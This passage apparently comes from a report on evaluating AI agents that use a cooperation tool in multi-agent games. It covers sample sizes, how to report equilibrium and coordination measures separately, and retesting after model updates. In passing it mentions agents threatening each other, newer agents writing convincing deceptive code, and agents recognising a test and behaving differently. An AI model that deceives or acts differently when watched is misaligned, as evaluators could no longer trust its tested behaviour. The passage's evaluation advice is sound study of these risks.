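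A tool's failures can be rare but harmful, so a test needs enough encounters to reveal them. If a designer sees no clashes in 300 independent encounters, the true rate could still be about 1%. Estimating a success rate of around 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 encounters. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination three times, so they rely on the totals and accept that they can't draw firm conclusions about any single combination.

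### How to read the results

A designer can't tell from a single average what to fix. Suppose agents choosing among the three contracts from the earlier example average 2.67. Five pairs in six may be signing the equal contract while the sixth pair clashes, or every pair may be signing "favour the first". In the first case, the agents need a better way to agree. In the second, they already agree every time, but half of the owners always get the worse deal, and a public coin toss would help those owners more than a better way to agree.

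This is why designers should report the four measures from the start of this report separately:

- **Best equilibrium:** Start with agents that all play for a good outcome, then let some of them switch to whatever pays best. If the outcome survives, it is probably stable for these agents.
- **Worst equilibrium:** Do the same with agents that defect, refuse every contract or threaten to use H. A test can reveal a stable bad outcome but can't prove that there isn't a worse one, so the designer should also calculate the minmax payoffs.
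- **Settling on the same outcome:** Count the encounters in which both agents act for the same equilibrium, and record which one it is.
- **Loss when they do not:** Average the payoffs over the remaining encounters only, and compare them with what the same agents earn without the tool.

For each measure, the designer should report each agent's payoff as well as the average. Individual payoffs would have revealed Claude's losses in the public goods game. If the agents set prices or check each other's work, the designer should report the effect on outsiders separately.

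Test results go out of date when owners change models. A newer agent may read contracts more accurately than the ones in *CoopEval*, but it may also write more convincing deceptive code. Whenever a widely used model changes, designers should repeat at least the games where failures do the most harm. Since agents may recognise a test and behave differently, the platform should keep collecting the same four measures after the tool is released.
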